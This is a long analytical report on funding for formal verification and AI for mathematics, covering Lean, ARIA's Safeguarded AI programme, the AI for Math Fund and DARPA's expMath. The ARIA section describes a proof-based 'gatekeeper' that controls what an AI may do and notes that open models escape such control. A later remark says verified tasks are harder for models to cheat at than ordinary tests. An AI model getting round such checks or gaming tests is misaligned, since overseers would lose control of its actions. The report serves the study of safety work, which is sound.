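The number of these other kernels has grown. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site that opened in April 2026, listed 36 entries in late November, including one written in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. It tests each entry on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Most entries accepted none of the invalid proofs, though some gave no verdict on a few. The fastest checked all of Mathlib in about a minute of processor time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel. But the tests mostly use known tricks,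 and several entries appear from their names to be related to nanoda and may share its bugs.

Most users do not run a second checker. The Lean FRO plans a command called `lake check` that rechecks a whole project with the official kernel or another one, and a "paranoid" setting that uses every kernel shipped with Lean. It has also released con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. Lean checked that proof, so con-leche adds a safeguard but does not replace independent checkers.

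### Shorter roadmaps and libraries written by AI

In 2026 the Lean FRO switched from yearly to six-month roadmaps, saying the field was changing too quickly to plan a year ahead. The current roadmap covers September 2026 to February 2027. It drops work on a debugger because AI agents are already good at isolating bugs, and compiler engineers are scarce and have more useful work to do.

Slow delivery may be another reason for shorter plans. In its previous roadmap, the Lean FRO promised an automatic code formatter, a new notation for verifying programs, and compiler support for storing objects more efficiently by July 2026. The new roadmap still lists the formatter and the notation as unfinished, and postpones the compiler work to 2027. De Moura had also said that 2026 would be the last year with significant changes to the language, which matters to anyone maintaining proofs because each such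 change can break them.

The new roadmap includes three AI projects: Hex, Tau Ceti and Palomar. Hex is a family of computer algebra libraries. People write the specifications, and AI agents write the programs and proofs. The Lean FRO describes the results as already competitive with the best unverified software. If so, Hex would be a good example of verified code that people might also choose for its speed.

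Tau Ceti is a mathematical library in which people choose the goals and AI agents write everything. AI reviewers judge each contribution against published rules, which include checking for vacuous statements and wrong translations, the same kind of error as the missing "same elements" condition. The developers accept that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first, but they expect errors to show up as more theorems depend on each definition. This is plausible for heavily used definitions but less so for obscure ones. They are building the library to keep a significant part of AI-written mathematics open to everyone.

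Kim Morrison launched Palomar, a public registry of verified results, in August 2026. It checks each proof with Lean and publishes the exact statement, the libraries it depends on and reviewers' comments. A registry cannot determine whether a statement means what its author intended, but it gives other people one place to check.

### Whether shared tools are the best-placed money

The case for funding Lean is that an improvement such as a faster elaborator helps all its users, including mathematicians, Amazon's engineers and AI companies, but none of them has much reason to pay for the others' benefit. Harmonic describes Lean as the backbone of its mission, but its $300,000 contribution is small and would cover the Lean FRO's costs for about three weeks at the estimated rate.

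The same breadth weakens the case for differential development. Lean's kernel can check millions of proof attempts without a human grader, which gives AI companies a training signal. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. Amazon Science calls proof generation in Lean a key method for training models that make fewer errors. If that is right, some of the funding also speeds up progress in general AI reasoning, which helps people find software flaws as well as proofs.

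How much it does so is uncertain. Amazon has a reason to emphasize Lean's importance, and laboratories can also train models on ordinary software tests or with other proof assistants. The effect probably also differs between projects. Extracting training data from Mathlib, one of the Mathlib Initiative's goals, directly helps whoever trains models, while independent kernels and program-verification tools mostly help people who want to check proofs or programs.

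Some people doubt that the mathematical work bears on AI safety. When Rajarshi, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, sought support for training more people to formalize graduate-level mathematics, a commenter objected that the training addressed the risk of AI being "dumb" and not the more serious risk of AI being smart. This is a fair objection to Mathlib as a safety project, but it applies less to verified software, which has to withstand capable attackers.

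Firms that depend on Lean were unlikely to pay for it in 2023, though they might have done so later without the early donors. Harmonic, the first start-up to build on Lean, launched only in June 2024, and Amazon's large donation came three years after the Lean FRO began. The early donors therefore probably brought Lean's development forward, although de Moura and the volunteers would have continued in some form anyway.

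By 2026 the argument is much weaker for general development. Amazon uses Lean to verify the rules that limit what its AI agents may do, so it has a commercial reason to keep the language well maintained. Byron Cook, who leads Amazon's automated reasoning group, says in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* that developing Lean in the open lets users and auditors inspect the tools. That is a good reason for Amazon to fund an independent nonprofit, but Amazon is Lean's largest donor and now also employs its chief architect, so other donors would make the nonprofit's independence more credible.

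Amazon has less reason to pay for Mathlib's reviewers or for rechecking other people's proofs, so a new donor's money would probably make more difference to that work. Tau Ceti's developers, for example, pay for the first AI reviews themselves, although they say "we don't really have a budget even for this", and they have switched off automatic reviewing for now. They hope large contributors will eventually cover the cost of reviews.

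## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA started its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme because David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, thought that proofs could make powerful AI safe to use. It is the only large public programme that began with that aim; DARPA wanted military vehicles that hackers could not take over, and most of Lean's donors wanted better tools for mathematics. Within two years of the start, ARIA had cancelled the programme's largest planned grant, appointed a new director and turned to cybersecurity.

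### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple set out the plan in the programme's original thesis, published in February 2024. He proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only with a proof that its actions would stay within agreed limits.

Suppose a company wants an AI to balance an electricity grid. The world model would describe how power stations, demand and the weather affect the grid, and the specification might require the chance of a blackout in any year to stay below 1 in 10,000. The AI could control the grid only if a trusted program had checked a proof that the AI meets this specification in the world model. The proof would have to cover every plausible starting condition, of which there are infinitely many.

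Dalrymple planned to adapt existing frontier models for the hard parts. These models would help write the world model and the specification, search for the proofs, and retrain a powerful model into a neural network that is easier to verify. People would still audit the world model, because a proof based on a wrong model gives little assurance about the real grid.

Most researchers considered such guarantees impossible or impractical. Dalrymple divided the programme into areas that would each answer one of their doubts:

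- Nobody can state mathematically what "safe" means in the real world. ARIA would build a language and tools with which engineers who are not mathematicians could do so.
- AI that provably meets such a specification could not compete with ordinary AI. A machine-learning team would train a controller, in simulation, that beat uncertified ones on both performance and resilience.
- Nobody would use it. Applications teams would persuade an organisation to run such a system in practice.

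Dalrymple also had a political aim. He thought companies and governments expected AI with guarantees to take about 30 years of research and earn only 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI. A successful programme might change those estimates to 13 years and 6%. In his simplified game-theoretic model, this would be enough to turn a deadlock, in which nobody wants an agreement, into a stag hunt, in which each party does best by keeping an agreement as long as the others do.

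That was a lot to expect from a demonstration in one narrow domain. Cooperation in a stag hunt can also fail, because each party will abandon the agreement if it expects the others to.

### How ARIA divided the money

ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to a single machine-learning organisation. It expected to spend £14.2 million on three to six teams working on infrastructure and interaction, according to *ARIA*, a grant notice from Innovate UK Business Connect. That left £26.8 million for everything else.

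| Area | Purpose | Original plan | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | A mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs | Part of the remaining £26.8 million | 22 projects, some already closed |
| Infrastructure and interaction | Software to store and check proofs, and interfaces for the people who review them | £14.2 million | Continuing, with a share of the £18 million |
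| Machine learning | AI that writes world models, finds proofs and trains verifiable controllers | £18 million | Cancelled |
| Social and institutional research | Ways to decide which risks are acceptable, and who is accountable | Part of the remaining £26.8 million | Continuing |
| Applications | Use in real systems | Part of the remaining £26.8 million | Nine early projects, then £22 million for cybersecurity |

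ARIA renumbered these areas in 2026, so "Technical Area 2" means machine learning in its older documents and applications in its newer ones.

ARIA asked the 22 theory projects to jointly produce one dissertation-length definition of the new language. The projects cover subjects ranging from probability theory to category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. At least seven of the projects had closed by September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

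The nine early applications projects started in 2025 (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

The larger sums for tooling, machine learning and cybersecurity add up to £54.2 million. That would leave £4.8 million for the other 31 projects in theory and applications, or about £150,000 each, before any spending on social research. Either those grants were small or ARIA has since changed one of the larger sums.

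### The £18 million grant

ARIA began by paying up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals. On 25 June 2025 it opened the call for the full grant, and other teams could apply too.

The winner had to be a non-profit based in Britain, so companies and universities could take part only by creating a separate organisation. It needed a board whose sole mission was to serve humanity, and security strong enough to stop anyone from stealing its models. It also had to have pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders. Applicants had up to 40 pages to answer questions about the organisation and up to ten to answer the technical questions.

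One technical question was in effect about additionality. Applicants had to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do, then predict how their results would improve over two years through their own work and through general progress in AI.

Applications were due on 1 October, and the winner was to start work at the beginning of 2026. As the deadline approached, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose nobody. The officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive agreed.

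Dalrymple explained the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. He now expected many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop "to come online soon by default". The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the evaluation group METR showed the same. A dedicated team therefore seemed to him much less valuable than when he designed the programme.

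Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped its plan for a second round of physical applications, such as energy grids. It said it had designed the programme assuming that companies might not release dangerous models openly, and that this had since proved wrong.

Nora Ammann, who took over as director, gave a related reason in the May 2026 thesis. She wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would instead help society withstand attacks.

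This undermines the original plan more than Dalrymple's reason does. If frontier models improve faster than expected, a gatekeeper becomes easier to build. But a gatekeeper restrains only the AI that people choose to put behind it, and someone who downloads an open model to attack a power station won't do that. Defenders, however, don't need anyone else's agreement to make the power station's software harder to attack.

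### A toolkit for fleets of AI agents

Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS at DARPA.

ARIA moved the £18 million into the toolkit and expanded the toolkit's planned scope beyond physical systems to software, hardware and scientific models. Ammann argues that existing proof tools suit people, who write text files and wait for a checker to process them. She expects many AI agents to work together on proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far.

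The plan is to store programs, specifications and proofs in a database as structured objects. An agent can then look up which proofs depend on a given definition without searching through text. If two agents make conflicting changes, the database can identify the requirement that the combined version would break, whereas ordinary version-control software only shows which lines differ.

Ammann also wants "proof-aware writes", where the database can refuse a change unless a proof comes with it. For example, an agent could replace a stored sorting function with a faster one only by supplying a proof that the new version still meets the function's specification. Everything in the database that carries a proof then stays correct, provided the proof checker and its axioms are sound.

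Each agent would work on its own copy, and many checks would run at the same time. After a change, the system would recheck only what the change affects. This would help with some of the upkeep that made seL4 expensive, because the database can find the proofs that a change has broken, but an agent would still have to repair them.

The toolkit's theory is just as ambitious. Ammann compares it to the relational model of 1970, the mathematical idea behind most business databases. The language is meant to describe a computer program, a chemical process and a neural network in the same terms, so that engineers can combine them in one world model. It is also meant to distinguish risks with known probabilities from uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to.

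Lean already has a large library, and AI companies have trained models to write Lean code. If ARIA's language is new, it will start without either advantage. ARIA will release its toolkit as open source, along with examples such as a verified firewall. Dalrymple hopes that frontier laboratories will use them as training tasks, which would be harder for a model to cheat at than ordinary software tests. The next generation of models would then be better at using ARIA's tools, although the training could also make them better at finding flaws to exploit.

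ARIA originally wanted the machine-learning organisation to work in a secure environment and guard its ideas and models, but it now wants everyone to have the tools.

### A certificate that is hard to find and easy to check

An ordinary step-by-step proof may be infeasible for some systems. Ammann's plan relies on certificates, which are mathematical objects whose existence implies that a system is safe. A very simple electricity grid shows how one works.

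Let x be the distance between the grid's frequency and its target, and let y be an outside disturbance, such as a sudden rise in demand. Every second, the controller halves the deviation, the disturbance adds to it, and the disturbance itself fades by half:

- New x = 0.5x + y
- New y = 0.5y

To find out whether the grid settles down from every starting point, engineers can look for a measure of its disturbance that always falls, instead of simulating one starting point after another.

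The obvious candidate, x² + y², doesn't work. If x and y are both 1, it equals 2. A second later x is 1.5 and y is 0.5, and the quantity has risen to 2.5. But suppose the disturbance counts four times as much:

- V = x² + 4y²
- New V = (0.5x + y)² + 4(0.5y)² = 0.25x² + xy + 2y²
- V − new V = 0.75x² − xy + 2y² = 0.5x² + (0.5x − y)² + y²

The last expression is a sum of squares, so it is positive and V falls unless x and y are both zero. Since 0.5x² + y² is always at least a quarter of V, V falls by at least a quarter every second from any starting point, so the grid must settle down.

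The same calculation also limits how far the grid can deviate along the way. Since x² never exceeds V, and V never rises, a grid that starts with x and y both equal to 1 has V = 5 and can never deviate by more than √5, or about 2.24. The true maximum is 1.5, so the certificate's bound is correct but loose.

Mathematicians call V a Lyapunov function. Finding it required a good guess, the number 4, while checking it took three lines of algebra. A person can make that guess for two variables, but a real grid may have thousands, and a neural network controlling it has no short formula. Ammann therefore wants AI to train a second neural network to serve as V. A separate checker then tests whether V falls. If the checker finds a state in which V rises, the database stores that counterexample for the next attempt.

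Checking a certificate is easier than finding one, but it can still be difficult when V is a large neural network, because the checker has to show that V falls in every possible state. The certificate also depends on the world model. If the model assumes that disturbances fade but real ones grow, the grid can fail even though the algebra is correct.

Part of the toolkit is meant to help the people who approve specifications and world models by looking for edge cases and hidden assumptions. It might have caught the sorting specification that an empty list could satisfy. Ammann also funds research on how a regulator could accept a company's proof without seeing its confidential designs, and on who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

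### The cybersecurity call

On 20 May 2026, ARIA opened a £20 million call for proposals to test whether AI can make verified software practical for cyber defence. Attackers normally have an advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to secure every possible one. ARIA argues that proofs could reverse this, because a program that provably cannot do anything outside its specification leaves attackers no flaws to exploit.

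In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter encouraging people to apply, Ammann explains why finding and fixing bugs with AI is not enough. Better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders must also install each fix, often on old systems that are hard to switch off. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs.

ARIA limits the claim to attacks that send data to a running program. It excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical eavesdropping on hardware. ARIA estimates that proofs could prevent attacks responsible for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so most of the losses would remain even with perfectly verified software.

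The call had places for three to six "Blue Teams", with £2.5–3.5 million each, to build and verify software. A single independent "Red Team" would receive £2–3 million to attack all of it. They work in eight-week sprints:

- For six weeks, a Blue Team builds a component and proves that it meets its specification. The Red Team can watch.
- For one week, the Red Team tries to break in and records every attempt.
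- In the last week, the Blue Team studies the results and agrees a new target with ARIA.

A week is short compared with the six weeks HACMS gave its attackers for an assessment, but these attackers can prepare while they watch and use AI to attack. The frequent attacks should reveal a bad specification within two months instead of at the end of the programme.

ARIA expects a Blue Team to employ two to four people and spend up to £200,000 on computing per sprint. A team that started in September 2026 has time for at most eight sprints before the end of November 2027, so its computing could cost up to £1.6 million, about half of a typical grant. Much of that will presumably pay for commercial AI models. ARIA once planned to pay a non-profit to develop the abilities that these models provide.

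One of the suggested targets is software that manages a private network built with WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections. The software decides which devices can find and reach each other. Its specification would state that only authorised devices can do so, and the proof would have to cover every way the network can change. For example, if an administrator removes a stolen laptop while another device is changing its key, the laptop must still lose access. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the system issuing identities can be trusted. An attacker who gets that system to approve a new device could still get in.

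Other suggested targets include an SSH server (SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote computer) and proof checkers themselves. Including proof checkers looks prudent given the bugs people found in Lean's kernel that summer.

ARIA's rules are meant to get the results used. Teams must publish all their specifications and proofs. They own the software, but if they take no steps towards using or selling it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require them to release it freely. ARIA will not fund projects that produce only tools and no finished security component.

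The first applications were due on 1 July. ARIA initially planned to review later ones about once a month but switched to quarterly batches, and Innovate UK Business Connect gave the next deadline as 31 October. In early December, ARIA was still accepting proposals but had not set a date for the next batch. It may decide not to fund anyone in a given round.

By November 2026 ARIA had announced eight projects totalling £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. The call had offered slightly less money for fewer projects. The projects' targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. On the planned timetable, the earliest teams would have finished only one sprint by then, so it is too soon to judge their work.

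### Redundant money, or money better placed?

The cancelled grant could be evidence that public funding for AI verification is redundant. Dalrymple designed the grant and had reason to defend it, yet he concluded that the AI companies would do much of the work anyway. His forecast looks right for finding proofs. Ammann now tells applicants to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on", and general-purpose models are good enough for ARIA to base a £20 million call on them.

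However, the grant was meant to fund AI that models the physical world and controllers that are easy to verify, as well as proof search. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve at mathematics and programming, but much weaker reasons to train a grid controller with a provable limit on blackouts. ARIA has dropped the second round of physical applications, which would have shown whether mainstream AI development was producing those abilities too. The grant's conditions may also have reduced the number of applicants. A new British non-profit that needed outside donors and excellent security, and had only two years to finish, would have struggled even if AI had progressed more slowly.

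The other reading is that ARIA moved the money to where it makes more difference. This is most convincing for the cybersecurity projects because, as with Lean, no single user has enough reason to pay for work that benefits everyone. Better AI models will make these proofs cheaper, but somebody still has to choose the target, agree on the specification and persuade people to install the result. ARIA pays for all of this work and for attackers to test it.

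The case for the toolkit is less clear, because Dalrymple's argument against the grant also applies to it. If AI agents will soon carry out long research projects on their own, they may also be able to build a database for proofs. Amazon and other donors are already paying to improve Lean. ARIA's theory is more distinctive, since Lean's funders are not trying to create a common language for power grids, epidemics and neural networks. But ARIA has cut back its applications in those same areas.

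So the cancellation is good evidence against paying a small new organisation to compete with frontier laboratories at finding proofs, but weak evidence against funding the rest of verification. Its drawback is that the programme has largely moved away from its original aim of proving things about the behaviour of AI systems, which few others were willing to fund. Most of its new applications protect ordinary software from attackers who use AI. That is useful and probably more achievable, but it does not make a powerful AI system safer to put in charge of a grid.

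### The end of the programme in 2027

ARIA plans to end the programme in late 2027. Under the June 2025 timetable, the theory teams would hand over their definition of the language in September 2026, and the engineers would finish the toolkit in August or September 2027. If that schedule still holds, people will have only a few months to use the finished toolkit before ARIA's funding ends.

The engineers were then supposed to hand the code to the machine-learning organisation to maintain. When ARIA cancelled the grant, it also lost the toolkit's future maintainer. Ammann lists the code's long-term maintenance among her open questions. The Lean FRO faces a similar deadline, but it has many more users and a large corporate donor. Few people will depend on a toolkit that is a few months old enough to pay for its upkeep.

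The cybersecurity teams have more options, because they can sell their software or get it adopted into products that people already use. Ammann may offer extra money to teams that are close to doing so, and is considering another call for applications in 2027. Teams that finish on schedule have 12 months, until November 2028, to begin commercial or practical use. Even so, for most of their targets, the defence date, when most users run a verified version, will probably fall after the programme closes.

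## The AI for Math Fund

The AI for Math Fund gave $18 million to 29 teams, while ARIA planned to give £18 million to one organisation. The fund regrants money from the trading firm XTX Markets. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy invites proposals, chooses among them and pays the grants, so XTX doesn't need staff who can judge a proposal about number theory. The drawback is that nobody has to make the projects fit together, whereas ARIA asked 22 theory teams for a single definition.

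### Three announcements and $31.5 million

The fund opened in December 2024 with $9.2 million. Renaissance Philanthropy asked for software tools, datasets, "field building" such as textbooks and courses, and high-risk ideas. Applicants had five weeks to send a short application (Constantin, 2024, *AI for Math Fund announcement*). The fund received 280 applications. The University of Cambridge, one of the winners, reports that XTX doubled its contribution to $18 million because so many of them were good.

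In September 2025 the fund chose 29 projects, about one in ten applications. The average grant was about $620,000, but sizes varied widely. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* describes a three-university project to build AI assistants for Isabelle. The University of York received £114,000 (roughly $154,000).

In March 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced another $13.5 million, with $10.5 million for grants and $3 million for micro-grants and field building. This adds to the earlier $18 million, which includes the original $9.2 million, and brings the total to $31.5 million. The press release is dated 5 March 2025, but that must be a mistake, because the release describes the 2025 winners and sets a deadline of 30 March 2026.

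Each new grant is worth $100,000 to $1 million and lasts 12 to 24 months. At the first round's average grant, $10.5 million would pay for about 17 projects. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* gave August 2026 as the decision date, but the fund's website lists only the 2025 winners.

XTX has committed more than £350 million to charities since 2020, much of it for mathematics. It employs mathematicians and uses machine learning to forecast prices, so it could benefit from better tools and more people trained to use them. Its competitors could benefit too, because the fund requires teams to publish their code, data and results. XTX's founder, Alex Gerko, separately gave $10 million to the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative.

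XTX also funds projects directly. Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026) announced XTX's funding for the Langlands Lab, which will use AI to produce new mathematics and Lean to check it. The grant is more than a third of what all 29 teams together received in 2025. The lab's leader, Kevin Buzzard, already ran one of the fund's projects.

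### What four of the grants have produced

Buzzard's earlier project has the clearest results. *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* (Jasutan) describes a two-year grant to hire four researchers and state hundreds of recent theorems in Lean without proving them. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) released the first 50 in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Each is the main result of a paper in the *Annals*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics.

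The team first rated 207 papers by how hard their main theorems would be to state. A rating of 1 means Mathlib already has every definition needed, and 5 means writing the definitions would be a major research project.

| Difficulty of stating the theorem | Papers | Stated in Lean | Proved in Lean by 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
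| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Writing the statements by hand took ten months. After people had reviewed all of them, the team had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption. One of these theorems gives an upper bound on a positive probability, and the bound is an expression multiplied by log ℓ. The bound is 0 when ℓ is 1, which is impossible for a positive probability, so the theorem needs the condition that ℓ is at least 2.

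Even after experts had written and reviewed the statements, 22% were wrong. These theorems are far more complicated than a specification for sorting, but human review alone still seems a weak safeguard. People and AI models together did better; nobody has reported another wrong statement since the release.

On 17 August 2026, the statements went onto LeanEval, a public leaderboard that checks submitted proofs. In under seven weeks, AI systems proved 40 of the 50. A system from the company Axiom proved all 40, and one built on GPT-5.6 Sol proved 34. The entrants set their own computing budgets and could use human help, so the ranking is a poor guide to which system is best. All these theorems also had published proofs that an AI could translate. Stating the theorems took much longer than proving most of them.

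The second project connects Mathlib with the L-functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB), an online encyclopedia of number theory that contains over a billion statements. MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery* explains that a person or an AI agent working in Lean could search the database, try many facts, and formalize only the few used in the finished proof. Searching stored results also avoids repeating thousands of processor-years of computation.

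Andrew Sutherland, one of the project's leaders, gives an example from Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One step depends on a fact about the rational points on a particular curve. Computer algebra programs confirm it easily, but proving it by hand is unrealistic, and formalizing it may be hard.

The database's facts would enter Lean as unproved assertions, so an error in the database could lead to a false theorem. Comparator allows only approved axioms, so it should reject a finished proof that still relies on one of these assertions.

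This project is at an earlier stage. According to slides from MIT, some of the database's definitions link to Mathlib, and the team hopes to add Lean downloads for each page. The team held a workshop in Norwich in summer 2026, and MIT's *Bridging the LMFDB and Lean* announces a second for January 2027.

The third project links Lean to Macaulay2, a program for algebra with polynomials. Suppose x + y = 0 and a mathematician wants to prove that x³ + y³ = 0. Macaulay2 can help find the missing factor:

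- x³ + y³ = (x + y)(x² − xy + y²)

Lean multiplies out the right-hand side to check the equation. The first factor is zero, so the product is zero. Such factors, like the certificates in ARIA's plan, are harder to find than to check.

Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* (2025) says the link will work in both directions, so Macaulay2 users can turn their computations into formal proofs. Ballard, Leykin and colleagues' conference paper *A Macaulay2-Lean interface for proofs in Lean* presents the team's interface.

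York's project is the one most directly about software. University of York's *Researchers receive £114k For new AI project* (2025) describes using language models to prove the mathematical conjectures that arise when engineers check whether a program behaves as intended. The models will also look for false conjectures, which can reveal design mistakes before anyone uses the program. The researchers hope to apply this work to robots. The description dates from the start of the project, so it gives aims but no results.

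### Would the work have happened anyway?

The fund says it supports projects that are "less likely to happen in a business-as-usual scenario". Some of its projects meet this test of additionality better than others.

The Macaulay2 link has the weakest case for funding. In June 2025, three months before the awards, *LeanM2* (Ahuja, 2025) announced a working prototype of a similar link. *DSLean* (Rowney, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) then presented a version only 315 lines long that can prove the example above and also handles more unusual number systems. *Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) likewise leaves the heavy computation to an outside program and checks the answer in Lean. The fund's team is also building a link in the other direction, from Macaulay2 to Lean, but Lean users would have had much of the benefit without the grant.

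However, Rowney and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA's expMath programme and Convergent Research for part of their funding. "Business as usual" for this kind of work therefore includes other grants, and the fund may sometimes replace public money.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main public source of funding for American mathematicians. In August 2025 it announced more than $74 million for six mathematics institutes. One of them is the new Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM) at Carnegie Mellon University, which would receive about $12 million if the money were split equally. The NSF's *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI)* call, which closed in October 2026, offered another $8.5 million, though mainly for using mathematics to understand AI. Private funding is also growing. The Simons Foundation (2026)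 launched a $15 million effort in October to help mathematicians adapt to AI.

The LMFDB project is harder to judge. Roe (2024) wrote in *Lean and the LMFDB* on 30 December 2024 that he and Sutherland were starting to plan it. The fund's first call was open at the time, so it may have prompted the idea or may only have offered to pay for it. Either way, a company has little reason to spend two years connecting a free database to a free library.

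The case for the *Annals* dataset is stronger. Other groups also collect formal statements, but one of them, ArXivLean, extracts theorems from recent papers automatically and skips any that need a definition missing from Mathlib. For the *Annals* dataset, Buzzard's team wrote the missing definitions and added most of them to Mathlib, where everyone can use them. Collecting statements quickly can also introduce errors. Formal Conjectures, a much larger collection of 3,604 statements, has needed 511 corrections.

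Renaissance Philanthropy could test its criterion more directly by asking what happened to the 251 applications it rejected. The fund probably made less difference than its winners' results suggest if most of the strongest rejected projects went ahead with other money, and more if most of them stalled. XTX doubled its contribution because there were so many good applications, and their number is some evidence that researchers lacked other sources of funding.

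### Grants of two years in a field that changes in months

A team that applied in January 2025 and received a two-year grant that September will finish in late 2027, nearly three years after applying. AI has already changed a great deal since the team applied. When Imperial announced Buzzard's grant, Jasutan wrote that current technologies were limited to "school-level mathematics". By October 2026, AI systems had proved the main theorems of 40 *Annals* papers in Lean.

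Specialised provers are the most likely to be out of date by the time a grant ends. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model that solved 86.1% of a standard set of competition problems, given 32 attempts at each. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model about 167 times larger, solved 82.4%. This helps researchers without much computing power, but it also means a much smaller model can overtake a leading prover within about a year. The roughly 800,000 training examples that Leang and colleagues checked with Lean may stay useful longer than the model.

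Some of the fund's own projects run the same risk. The team from UCLA and Princeton is developing algorithms that search for proofs, and EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* describes a system for formalizing mathematics. General models are improving at both tasks. New theory about how to search could still be valuable, but a tool whose main advantage is a higher success rate probably won't be.

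Datasets stay useful for longer, though not for every purpose. The *Annals* collection can measure little further progress because 40 of its 50 theorems have been proved, but other proofs can still build on its statements and definitions. Most of the other 157 papers still need definitions in fields such as symplectic geometry and Lie theory. Browning and colleagues suggest taking some from Tau Ceti, the library that AI agents write, as long as people review each one carefully. If that works, writing definitions will also take less effort, and the main constraint will be reviewing them.

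Trained people are a good investment because someone who can tell whether a Lean definition is right becomes more useful as AI writes more of them. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Summer Fellowship* offered seven students ten weeks with the fund's teams in 2026. The stipends were $20,000 to $30,000 each, or at most $210,000 altogether, which is under 1% of the fund's total. Expanding the programme looks like a better use of new money than funding another prover.

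Smaller and faster grants would also help. The fund now offers seed grants of up to $100,000 and reviews applications as they arrive, so a team can start on a problem while it still matters. The main 2026 round allowed about five months between the first deadline and the decisions.

As soon as the fund opened, readers disagreed about whether it would make AI safer. In the launch announcement, Tom Kalil, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, said that combining AI and mathematics could improve "the reasoning capability of AI systems" as well as mathematics and verifiable code. Under a copy of the announcement on the forum site GreaterWrong, one commenter doubted that speeding up AI for mathematics was desirable. Another replied that proposals for guaranteed safe AI depend on AI for mathematics. The first would have preferred to fund safety guarantees "into which you can plug in AI capabilities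 once they arise anyway", but the second answered that building such guarantees itself required better AI.

The defender had a reasonable point in 2024, but much of that better AI now exists, which strengthens the case for spending on specifications and on software that people use. The fund has done little of this so far. Sheffield's work on Isabelle could help, since seL4's proof is written in Isabelle, but York's project on checking software received less than 1% of the first round.

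## DARPA's Exponentiating Mathematics programme

DARPA's Exponentiating Mathematics programme (expMath) is probably larger than the AI for Math Fund and pays for even less work on software. DARPA wants an AI "co-author" that speeds up pure mathematics by orders of magnitude. It chose 13 university-based teams in March 2026, four months after ARIA announced that general AI progress had made its own £18 million grant unnecessary. Such progress has since made parts of DARPA's plan largely unnecessary too.

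### Two groups of teams

DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)*, gave two reasons why mathematics advances slowly. Mathematicians have to break each problem into lemmas, smaller statements that together prove the theorem, and finding useful ones takes a lot of trial and error. They then have to prove every lemma without leaving gaps. DARPA cited the gap in Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took more than a year to repair. A proof assistant such as Lean would catch such gaps, but DARPA considered translating between ordinary mathematical language and Lean "exceedingly difficult".

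One group of teams builds the AI, which should take a theorem, propose lemmas, state them in Lean, prove them and translate the proofs back into ordinary language. Another group designs tests and runs them every six months. No organisation can belong to both groups, and the builders hand over their software about a month before each test. This arrangement is better than the one in the Isolette experiment, where the tool's own developers judged how well it worked.

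DARPA strongly encourages teams to release their software under open-source licences. It does not require this, but it considers intellectual property plans when choosing among applicants.

### Restoring a missing lemma

DARPA suggested a test in which evaluators remove a lemma from a paper and ask the AI to restore it.

The theorem is that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7, 11 and 19 do. Suppose there were only finitely many, and let N be one less than 4 times their product. N also leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, so by a lemma it has a prime factor q that does too. Since q is one of the primes in the product, it divides N + 1 as well as N. It therefore divides 1, which is impossible.

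If the evaluators delete the lemma, nothing explains where q comes from. The AI has to supply four things:

- The lemma: every positive whole number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too.
- The Lean statement, in which `%` gives the remainder and `∣` means "divides": `n % 4 = 3 → ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ p ∣ n ∧ p % 4 = 3`
- A proof that Lean accepts. Since n is odd, each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3. Two numbers that leave remainder 1 have a product that also leaves remainder 1, because (4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1. If every prime factor left remainder 1, n would too, so at least one must leave remainder 3.
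- An explanation of that proof in ordinary language.

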